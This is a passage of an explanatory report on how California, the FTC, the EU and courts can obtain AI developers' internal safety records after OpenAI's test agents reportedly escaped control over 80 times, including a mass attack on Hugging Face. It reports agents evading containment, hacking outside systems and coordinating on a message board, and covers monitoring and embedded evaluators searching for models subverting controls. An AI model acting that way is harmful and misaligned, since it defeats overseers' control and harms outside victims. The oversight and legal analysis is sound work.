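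Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief officials for hours without giving them a single internal document. In a briefing, its representatives choose what to describe and officials must trust the description, whereas a dated alert would show who received the warning and when. But seven weeks is not long for a large investigation, and companies often produce records in stages. The redactions might protect privileged material, trade secrets or other companies' privacy. The public has not seen the full correspondence about the subpoenas or a court ruling on whether OpenAI's response was adequate. NPR, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press mention no petition by California to enforce the subpoenas.

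Bonta's office has also sought information without going through OpenAI. When it announced the subpoena, and again when it sued, it invited anyone who knew of this or similar incidents to contact it. An employee who responded could tell the state which records to request by name, which would make it much harder for the company to stick to a vague answer.

### More than 80 losses of control

In its complaint, California says OpenAI recently "admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents over 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found independently.

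So OpenAI had given the attorney general a figure that the public learned only because the state sued. This is slightly inconsistent with the complaint's claim that OpenAI supplied mostly public material, though OpenAI may have given the figure in a briefing or a letter rather than in its response to the subpoenas.

It's hard to say how alarming the number is without knowing what OpenAI counted. The complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control, so one incident could be the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, or a single agent opening a web page it should not have been able to reach. The number of tests also matters, because 80 escapes in a few hundred runs would mean that the containment hardly worked, while 80 in billions would be a tiny proportion, although one bad escape can still do great harm. The true total may also be higher, since the company's search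 of old records was still finding new incidents months after they happened.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly cautions that the 80 are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI probably knew of incidents it had not made public. The explanation may be innocent, since it could have described several incidents in one public account or finished its count after its last disclosure. Even deliberately withholding some incidents would not prove that it broke a reporting law, because SB 53 requires reports only of critical safety incidents, and those reports go to the state confidentially. OpenAI also says it notified affected organisations, so the victims may have been informed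 even if it did not disclose the incidents publicly.

A table would answer most of these questions if it listed, for each incident, the date, what the agent reached, who first noticed, when that person told someone with authority, and when any outside victim learned of it. OpenAI presumably has much of this information, since it would have needed some kind of list to produce its figure. The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the "full universe" of incidents, which in effect means giving the state a total without the details of each incident.

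California also needs internal records to prove the rest of its case. It claims that the July attack was foreseeable, that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs, and that the company broke its own internal policies. NPR reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI's published technical report helps with the first two claims because it describes the alert of 27 June and the takeover of a shared service in early July. But the public can't tell from that report whether any engineer objected when the tests resumed on 7 July, or what answer they got.

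### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC sent its civil investigative demands on 14 October, two weeks after saying it was investigating, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News. Their contents are less certain, because the details come from Axios' reporting, which relied partly on an unnamed source. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers the security incidents, privacy policies and marketing materials.

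Marketing materials matter to the FTC because it can act against deceptive and unfair business practices but has no general power to punish unsafe research. If a company told customers that it monitored its test agents constantly while its staff reported that monitoring was off, the two documents could support a deception case. A concern report that employees meant as a technical warning would then be evidence about the company's advertising. California makes a similar comparison in alleging that OpenAI's safety assurances were misleading.

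A civil investigative demand from the FTC can require a company to hand over existing documents, answer written questions and testify under oath. A company that objects must first discuss its objections with FTC staff. It can then petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand, normally within 20 days of receiving it, and the FTC usually makes such petitions public. If the commissioners reject the petition and the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Courts largely defer to agencies at that stage, so negotiating the scope is often more useful to a company than challenging the demand outright.

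The FTC must generally keep the records it receives confidential and need not release them under the federal public records law. But it can use them in a lawsuit, share them with other law enforcement agencies under certain conditions, and provide them to Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore cannot assume that a document will stay with the FTC.

Axios' source also said the FTC planned to seek testimony from both companies' top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Officials would question them under oath, and an executive who had never read a report from the safety channel would have to explain why. The FTC can take testimony for its own investigations, but Congress summons its own witnesses, so CBS News appears to have been mistaken when it wrote that the FTC could compel the companies to testify "before Congress".

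Third parties are due to receive demands later. Neither CBS News nor Engadget names them, but METR and Redwood Research would be natural choices because both investigated the July attack. An outside evaluator may hold notes, transcripts and interview records that the company would rather not produce. A promise to keep these records confidential would not usually defeat a government demand, but it could lead the evaluator to ask for limits on their use.

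The FTC had announced no case against either company when California sued. Such investigations can take years, as Myrow notes.

### Requests from Brussels

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can impose these fines without going to court first. It can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient.

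Europe has no state attorneys general, but article 91 comes close to an equivalent of Alabama's action. The possible fine makes it stronger in one respect than a subpoena with no penalty attached. The Next Web, however, wrote in August 2026 that Europe had no equivalent.

The Commission's requests to OpenAI about its incidents could be formal or informal. Before a formal request, the AI Office can open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. A company that discloses little in an informal exchange takes a political risk, but a false or incomplete answer to a formal request can be an offence, even if the incident broke no rule.

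OpenAI could contest a formal request by arguing that the Act does not cover the unreleased model behind the July attack, though the argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fined company can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission must protect business secrets and other confidential information, so the engineer's report would not normally become public if the Commission obtained it.

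### Questions from legislators

Legislative committees usually begin with a letter, which a company can decline to answer. A congressional committee can also subpoena documents or testimony, as long as it has a legitimate legislative purpose. Passing a law on AI incident reporting would easily qualify. Companies have little chance of getting a court to block such a subpoena in advance, but they can negotiate, or refuse and defend themselves if the committee seeks contempt. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it sometimes declines.

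Members of Congress can publish what they obtain, so a congressional inquiry threatens confidentiality more than an FTC investigation does. They may also learn a lot from witnesses who don't work for the company. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them. Legislators can use that testimony to ask each company when a person last read the monitors' alerts, but it is too general to show what happened in a particular test.

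Foreign parliaments have more trouble compelling a company in San Francisco to give evidence. Australia's federal Parliament can punish contempt with fines or imprisonment, but a summons is difficult to enforce against someone abroad. Jason Kwon appeared before the Australian inquiry in October, but the most detailed evidence about the delay over the Medicare breach came from the Australian government's own emails and text messages. Once a company notifies a government, the government has its own copy of the notice and can publish it without asking the company for anything.

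### What a lawsuit adds

California gained access to discovery by suing. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case could have two benefits: a fuller account of what happened and a court order requiring better monitoring and safeguards.

In discovery, the state can request documents, require written answers under oath, and question employees in depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial. The engineer might have to explain what she meant by "unsafe", whom she told, and whether anyone asked her to change her report. Her manager would answer the same questions separately. The complaint lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies as it identifies them.

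OpenAI can object to requests that are irrelevant or excessive or that seek privileged information, and it can ask the judge for a protective order restricting who sees sensitive material. It can also demand documents from California and ask the court to dismiss the case before discovery gets far. But if OpenAI refuses a judge's order to produce something, the judge can make it pay costs, treat a disputed fact as proven or, in extreme cases, decide the lawsuit against it. Withholding an employee's warning could therefore help California prove that OpenAI ignored it.

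The penalties California seeks may matter less to OpenAI. International Business Times UK reports that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. The state may argue for a much larger count, for instance by treating every misleading statement to a customer as a violation. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

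Other plaintiffs can also use discovery to examine safety reports. Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. To prove this, the state would need the warnings and evidence of what managers did with them.

Most of what the parties exchange in discovery stays out of public view, and a settlement can keep it there, but witnesses at a trial normally testify in open court. The best example so far is Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

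The company's safety reviews came up in Musk's lawsuit, which was not about unsafe models, because they bore on the company's mission and on whether its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been honest with colleagues and the board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need to send a model due for release to the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before launch. She checked with Kwon, and his account did not match Altman's. Former directors also gave evidence about what the board knew of the company's safety processes. One of them, Helen Toner, had already said in a 2024 interview that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about those processes several times.

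This kind of testimony has advantages over an interview because witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and opposing lawyers can test their memories against documents. But it still reflects what each person remembers, years later, of a bitter dispute. The jury was there to consider Musk's claims, not to decide whether OpenAI's safety reviews were adequate.

The lawsuit also made a private complaint public. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Musk's lawyers questioned him about it under oath in October 2025, although he was not a party to the case, and the transcript was public within about a month.

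## Which internal reports a company may withhold

In the United States, a company that receives a subpoena or discovery request about a safety problem may be able to withhold some of what it has written. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that the company or its representatives prepared because they expected a lawsuit. The company has to show that one of these protections applies, and a judge who doubts the claim can read the documents privately before ruling.

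### When employees talk to the company's lawyers

The leading case on whose conversations with lawyers count as the company's own is the US Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel sent its foreign managers a questionnaire, then he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other people. Upjohn told the authorities about some of the payments, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. An appeals court held that attorney-client privilege covered only people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice.

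The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior and middle-ranking employees often have the facts that a lawyer needs. It set no general test, but it protected these communications because the employees had answered the lawyers' questions about their own jobs, on their superiors' instructions, so that the company could get legal advice. The employees also knew why the lawyers were asking, and the company had kept the answers confidential.

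The privilege covers what an employee said or wrote to the company's lawyer, but not the underlying facts. She can't refuse to say what she saw merely because she also told the lawyer about it. The tax agency had a list of the people Upjohn's lawyers had questioned, and had already interviewed about 25 of them itself.

Litigants sometimes take this rule to mean that they can read the lawyer's file, which the law firm McGuireWoods considers a misreading. Its *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the rule when she asked for the notes of a county lawyer who had investigated her claim.

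Thomas's notes also recorded what he thought of the answers, and the Supreme Court treated those parts as work product. An opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. The Court required a far stronger showing for a lawyer's notes of what witnesses said, because such notes reveal the lawyer's thinking about the case.

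The attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, so an employee can't use it to keep her interview with company lawyers secret if the company decides to give the notes to prosecutors. The lawyers usually begin such interviews by explaining that they represent the company and not her.

### Investigations that a company would have carried out anyway

Many companies investigate misconduct because a regulation or their own code requires it. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered whether privilege covers such an investigation. Harry Barko had accused his former employer, the military contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, of defrauding the government over contracts in Iraq, and he wanted the records of its internal inquiry. The trial judge ordered the company to produce them, reasoning that it had investigated to comply with defence regulations and its own policy, and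 would have done so even if it had not needed legal advice.

The appeals court reversed that order. It held that an investigation is privileged if obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even if the company also had to investigate for other reasons. This inquiry qualified because the company's legal department had directed it, even though the lawyers worked in-house and people who weren't lawyers had conducted many of the interviews on their behalf. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in *United States ex rel. Barko v. Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (2015).

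Courts in California are less likely to protect such reports than those in Washington, D.C. The federal appeals court for the western states held in 2021 that judges should look for the primary purpose of a communication, but left open whether it could ever be enough for legal advice to be one significant purpose. The Supreme Court agreed to hear that case but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding the question. California's state courts apply the state's own statute and look for the dominant purpose. A report written mainly to fix a test network and partly to inform a lawyer would therefore have a better chance of protection in Washington, D.C., than in San Francisco. California's rules will probably govern the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, because the claims rest on state law.

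### The breach report that Capital One had to produce

Companies often hire outside specialists to investigate a computer intrusion. *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) shows how a company can fail to establish that it may withhold the specialists' reports.

The bank Capital One had kept the security firm Mandiant on contract since 2015 to respond to incidents. After confirming a data breach in July 2019, the bank hired a law firm. Within days, the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction and deliver its report to them. The agreement covered the same work as Mandiant's existing contract, at the same rates. Capital One paid Mandiant first from a retainer it had classified as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity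 budget. It later relabelled the budget payments as legal expenses.

Under the court's two-part test, a document is work product if litigation was a real likelihood when someone prepared it, and if it would not have existed in essentially the same form without that prospect. Capital One easily satisfied the first condition, since a bank that has lost customers' data can expect lawsuits. It failed the second because it could not show that Mandiant would have written a different report under the old contract. The report had also gone to about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant, which suggested that the bank needed it for ordinary business.

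Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a security firm on call. The court replied that a company could use different vendors, different instructions or separate teams for the lawsuit and the repair work. It cited a case in which the retailer Target had run two investigations of a breach, a protected one for its lawyers and a separate one to establish how the breach had happened. Large AI developers can afford to do the same, but they would have to set up the second team before anyone writes the report.

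### Four documents from the engineer's company

Suppose California sues the invented company over its stray test agent and demands four documents: the engineer's Monday write-up, an automatic alert from the weekend, a lawyer's notes from an interview with the engineer, and an outside consultant's technical report.

The company would probably have to produce the employee's write-up of the network gap, because no lawyer had asked for it and she sent it to get the gap closed. Sending a copy to the legal department afterwards would not protect the original. If lawyers ran the reporting channel, the company could cite Kellogg Brown & Root and argue that she was giving them information they needed. That argument would be more convincing for an accusation of misconduct that the lawyers had to investigate than for a request to fix a network.

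The alert is even harder to withhold, because a program produced it before anyone had thought of a lawyer or a lawsuit and would have produced it anyway. If a manager forwarded it to the general counsel and asked whether the company had to report the incident, the question would be privileged, but the state could still get the alert from the monitoring system.

The interview notes have the strongest protection if the lawyer was gathering facts to advise the company and kept the notes confidential. California could instead question the engineer under oath about what the logs contained, when she read them and whom she told. If she had forgotten some of this, the state might argue that it needed the notes, but after *Upjohn* it would struggle to persuade a federal judge.

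A court might or might not let the company withhold the consultant's report. If the consultant already worked for the company, investigated under its usual contract and sent the result to the engineers who maintain the test network, the state would have a good argument that the report was an ordinary business document. The company would have a stronger case for withholding it if its lawyers had hired a separate team to answer questions about liability and had kept the report to themselves. Even then, the state could obtain the logs the consultant analysed and have its own expert examine them.

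### OpenAI's messages about deleted books

Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement have spent much of the case disputing its claims that it may withhold internal messages. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis, or LibGen. OpenAI used them to make two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, and deleted both in mid-2022. The authors want to know why it deleted them. If the messages show that OpenAI knew it was breaking the law, a court could award up to $150,000 for each work.

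On 1 October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's claims that its internal messages and emails were legal advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). One Slack conversation about deleting the LibGen material included Jason Kwon, then acting as one of the company's lawyers. Wang found that his only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear", as quoted in *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. She ruled that the new name wasn't privileged and that most of the messages contained no request for legal advice. A safety team that invited a lawyer into its incident channel could expect the same ruling if the lawyer stayed silent.

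On 24 November Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to produce communications in which its lawyers had discussed the deletion. According to the New York Daily News (2025), the order also covered internal references to LibGen that OpenAI had redacted or withheld. JD Supra's *Privilege Preserved* notes that the authors could also question OpenAI's in-house lawyers under oath.

Wang held that OpenAI had waived, or given up, its privilege, and gave three grounds:

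- OpenAI had told the authors in 2024 that it deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, and later claimed that all its reasons were privileged. If so, it had already disclosed one of them.
- It had kept changing its position, and in June 2025 had even tried to withdraw its 2024 statements.
- By denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully, it had made its own good faith an issue in the case.

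But the judge refused to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. The alleged piracy happened years before the messages about deletion.

The district judge overturned the November order on 6 February 2026, finding all three of its grounds clearly erroneous or contrary to law (Stein, 2026, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI's statement about non-use had not waived privilege, because it revealed no lawyer's advice. The company had always claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers, even if it sometimes described that claim badly. Defendants do not waive privilege over their lawyers' advice merely by denying an accusation, but they do if they rely on their state of mind as a defence, for example by testifying that they believed their conduct was legal.

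OpenAI obtained this result by giving up its good-faith defence. It told the court it would not argue at trial that it had believed it was acting lawfully. Stein also found that OpenAI's lawyers had improperly told a witness not to answer a question about unprivileged facts. At a hearing in January he had said the company's shifting position was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). His ruling did not set aside the October order on the Slack messages.

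OpenAI may have to make a similar choice in California's lawsuit. If an executive testified that the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July because its lawyers had approved it, the state could ask to see the approval. If the executive testified only that engineers had fixed the weaknesses they found, the lawyers' advice would probably stay privileged, but the state could still question the engineers about the repairs.

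### Google's lawyers on copy

Two federal judges have criticised Google for marking communications as privileged whether or not they were. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the government's monopoly case over internet search, found that Google had trained employees to add a lawyer to sensitive emails, mark them as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. During the lawsuit, Google's outside lawyers initially withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then released many of them after a second review. Mehta criticised Google's efforts to avoid leaving evidence for its opponents but imposed no sanctions.

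In April 2025, in a separate case over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema went somewhat further, writing that Google had misused the privilege and might well deserve sanctions. She did not impose any, because she had enough other evidence to find the company liable.

Copying a lawyer into an email does not make it privileged, but opponents can lose months challenging false claims of privilege. They may never challenge some false claims, because the list of withheld documents describes each one only briefly. An AI company that copied a lawyer into every incident thread could delay an investigation this way. It might also end up with fewer records, if staff wrote less with a lawyer watching.

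### What sharing a report gives away

A company can lose attorney-client privilege by voluntarily showing a privileged document to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a regulator that has promised to keep the document confidential, although one has allowed companies to share a document with a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. A California appeals court followed the majority rule in 2004. McKesson, a health-care company, had given its lawyers' report on accounting problems to federal authorities under confidentiality agreements, and the court held that investors suing the company could obtain it too.

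Work-product protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. A company usually keeps the protection after sharing a document with an ally, but not after sharing it with an opponent or with someone likely to pass it on to one. A regulator investigating the company often counts as an opponent. Sharing a document can also weaken a claim to protection without waiving it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) points out that the magistrate judge in the Capital One case used the report's distribution as evidence that the bank had wanted the report for business and regulatory reasons, without treating the distribution as necessarily a waiver.

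Whether privilege covers what a company shares with an outside evaluator depends on why the company brought the evaluator in. If a lawyer hires a technical expert to help interpret an agent's logs, their communications can remain privileged. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, came to OpenAI to investigate independently and publish their findings, so showing them a lawyer's interview notes would probably have waived the privilege. Showing them the agents' transcripts did not waive any privilege, because transcripts of a test run are not privileged.

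A company can publish a good deal about an incident and still withhold its lawyers' files. By Stein's reasoning, a public account that states when the alerts went off and what the agents did reveals no legal advice. The Kellogg Brown & Root case supports this view. After his first loss, Barko argued that the contractor had waived its privilege by referring to the investigation in a court filing and using the investigation records to prepare a witness. The appeals court again sided with the company in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Wilkins, 2015). It also overturned a finding that Barko had a substantial need for the factual parts of the records, according to Steptoe's *In Barko Litigation, DC Circuit Reinforces Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protection*.

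The company takes a greater risk if it publishes its lawyers' conclusions, such as a statement that counsel investigated and found no negligence. Opponents could then fairly ask to see the documents counsel had read. In federal cases, a company that intentionally discloses privileged material to a federal agency or in court must also disclose other documents on the same subject if fairness requires the court to consider them together.

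### Records that only some people may read

Many sensitive records aren't privileged. An engineer's report may describe a weakness that attackers could still use, and a transcript may contain trade secrets or a customer's data. A company generally can't refuse to produce such records in a lawsuit, but it can ask the judge for a protective order that limits who sees them and how they can be used. The strictest orders let the opposing lawyers and their experts read a document but keep it from the opposing party's own staff.

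Capital One had to hand over the Mandiant report under such an order. The customers' lawyers could use it, but the bank did not have to publish it. The court kept the bank's supporting memorandum under seal, and seems to have removed several passages from the published ruling.

A company may also redact part of a document and produce the rest. It may black out the sentence in an email where a manager asks for legal advice, for example. It may also remove personal details if the judge or the other side agrees, as OpenAI did with the 20 million ChatGPT conversations it had to produce. OpenAI had wanted to search that sample itself and produce only the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), but Wang refused. A company that chooses which records are relevant can leave out damaging ones, but if it removes only personal details,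 the other side can still read the rest.

A protective order could also keep the engineer's name out of public filings while allowing the state's lawyers to interview her. It would not hide her name from her employer, which already has the report. The judge needs stronger reasons to keep a document sealed at trial than during discovery.

California has complained that OpenAI redacted the messages it handed over, but neither side has said publicly what was redacted. The redactions may be proper, and a judge could check by reading the originals.

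A separate rule in SB 53 lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, either to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. Developers must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can still ask for it.

### In-house lawyers in Europe

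A company can withhold less from the European Commission. In a 2010 case brought by the chemicals company Akzo Nobel, the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege in the Commission's competition investigations does not cover advice from in-house lawyers, reasoning that a lawyer who is also an employee is not independent enough of the company. Privilege covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area that are connected with the client's rights of defence. On a strict reading, it excludes even communications with an outside law firm whose lawyers are qualified only in California.

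Suppose the engineer, on her manager's instructions, emails her company's general counsel to ask whether the company must report the agent's escape. The email would be privileged in an American court, but the Commission could probably demand it. The Court of Justice does not appear to have applied the 2010 rule to a request under the AI Act, although its argument about independence would apply equally well. American courts generally don't treat a forced disclosure as a waiver of privilege, so if the company wants to keep the email out of an American lawsuit, it should object to the Commission before handing it over.

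### Shields for safety reports

Privilege protects legal advice, so it covers safety reports only if they happen to pass through a lawyer. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals' safety reports directly. It covers reports and analyses of errors that a hospital collects to send to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal health department. With narrow exceptions, litigants can't obtain this material or use it in court, even if no lawyer ever saw it.

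The act does not protect a patient's medical record or other original records, so an injured patient can still find out what the hospital did. Courts have also limited hospitals' ability to use the act to withhold records that the law requires. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that the act did not protect adverse incident reports that state law required a hospital to make or keep.

A similar law for AI companies might protect the engineer's statement that the tests were unsafe, if her company had collected it for an outside safety body, but leave the logs open to investigators. That would give her more reason to write frankly. It would also deprive California of some of its best evidence when the state is trying to prove that a company ignored a warning.

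None of the AI laws in California, New York or the EU appears to give companies a right to withhold internal safety reports. The public records exemption in California's SB 53 covers only the state's copies of reports, so a litigant can still demand the company's own. EU authorities have a duty of confidentiality, but it doesn't allow a company to withhold its reports from them.

Congress has gone further for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Under a 2022 law, once the federal cybersecurity agency's reporting rule applies, litigants can't obtain or use the incident reports that companies submit to the agency, or documents created solely to prepare those reports. They can still obtain other records. A similar California law would protect the form that the engineer's company sent to the Office of Emergency Services, but not the write-up she submitted on Monday.

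## Who controls a channel, and how an order or settlement can change that

Control of a safety channel involves at least five powers: receiving reports, keeping records, investigating, deciding what to tell outsiders, and stopping work that someone has complained about. One executive could hold all five, but more often several people and organisations share them. A court or regulator can reassign one power without changing who holds the others.

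At the invented engineer's company, the compliance team receives her write-up. If she had reported anonymously, an outside hotline provider might have received the write-up first, and the provider's servers might hold the only complete copy of her exchange with the investigators. A state could then subpoena the provider as well as the company. The company's lawyers might investigate, and they would probably decide whether to tell the website's operator. But perhaps only the head of research or a board committee could stop the tests.

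Splitting the powers makes it harder for one embarrassed manager to bury a report, but it can also leave the people who could stop the work without the information they need. For instance, OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know about the agents' message board when testing resumed in July.

Some sharing is already compulsory in California, where SB 53 makes large developers show covered employees' reports to their directors every quarter. OpenAI has also accepted three other arrangements since 2025, which move different powers:

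| | 2025 undertakings to two states | White House Accord | November 2026 evaluator agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Safety committee's chair sees what the company's directors see | Board committee hears from an internal team and an outside evaluator | No new route for staff |
| Keeping records | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which shows evaluators some of them |
| Investigating | Safety committee may review safety practices | Outside evaluator checks whether controls work | Evaluators, within an agreed scope |
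| Disclosing | OpenAI, with regular meetings for California | OpenAI | Evaluators publish some findings, with limits |
| Stopping work | Safety committee can halt a release | OpenAI, whose board committee must see that problems are fixed | OpenAI |

### The undertakings to Delaware and California

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments from OpenAI.

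OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The corporation also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. On these matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments.

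The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. This account of his testimony comes from a review of the undertakings by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring. The campaign complains that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened. The review is hardly neutral, since it was written by lawyers from two advocacy groups, one of which, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI at the end of September.

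The committee has a weaker claim to information. Kolter may attend the corporation's board meetings and must receive whatever its directors receive about safety, but this helps only after management has informed the directors. If the engineer worked at OpenAI and her write-up went no further than the compliance team, these terms would not entitle Kolter to see it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the agents' earlier escapes before the Hugging Face attack. The review also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, although the corporation must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. The committee's part-time directors would need help to read through agents' logs. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

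Kolter was also the only member of the nonprofit's board who didn't sit on the corporation's board. The other members therefore had to approve the company's plans as directors of the corporation and restrain them as directors of the nonprofit. The undertakings required OpenAI to add another nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, and it had not named one by September.

The committee could probably suspend a dangerous test such as the engineer's, because it oversees model development as well as deployment and can require other safety measures. This is not entirely clear, because the undertakings expressly mention halting a release, but her agent escaped during internal testing. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question.

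Under OpenAI's undertakings to California, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and must supply timely information about the company's operations. OpenAI must also give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. No clause requires it to report that an agent has escaped. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the attorney general can take the dispute to San Francisco's Superior Court, but would have to win a ruling there before OpenAI risked contempt. Ending the agreement requires the written consent of both sides.

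### The White House Accord

The accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also gives a board committee a role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator are each to check that these controls work. An independent board committee receives their reports and is responsible for ensuring that the company fixes the problems they find.

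This moves some of the power to receive reports, because an outside evaluator can tell directors about a fault without relying on the managers who caused it. But the accord, as Business Standard describes it, gives individual employees no route of their own. The engineer's concern would reach the committee only if the internal team or the evaluator thought it worth mentioning.

The accord lets companies choose their own evaluators. It names no common government auditor and requires no single testing method, although the signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards. The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and President Trump called the approach "self-policing". Ignoring the accord would not in itself break the law, but a company that falsely advertised such a committee could face a deception case.

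### Four evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's alignment tests; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. OpenAI calls them "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links their work to the White House Accord.

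The assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for models trying to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including while OpenAI's own staff are using the models. This could uncover an incident that no employee had reported.

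Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. The blog thezvi quotes these terms and a stricter one, under which Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain what it could not conclude as a result.

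Suppose the engineer worked at OpenAI and wanted to tell one of Apollo's team about her stray agent. OpenAI has approved a list of employees whom the team may talk to. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone who isn't on the list approaches the team, the team must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. She couldn't report to Apollo confidentially, because OpenAI would know that she had approached the team. Apollo also couldn't publish her account on her word alone, though it might be able to publish what happened if it found the agent's transcript itself.

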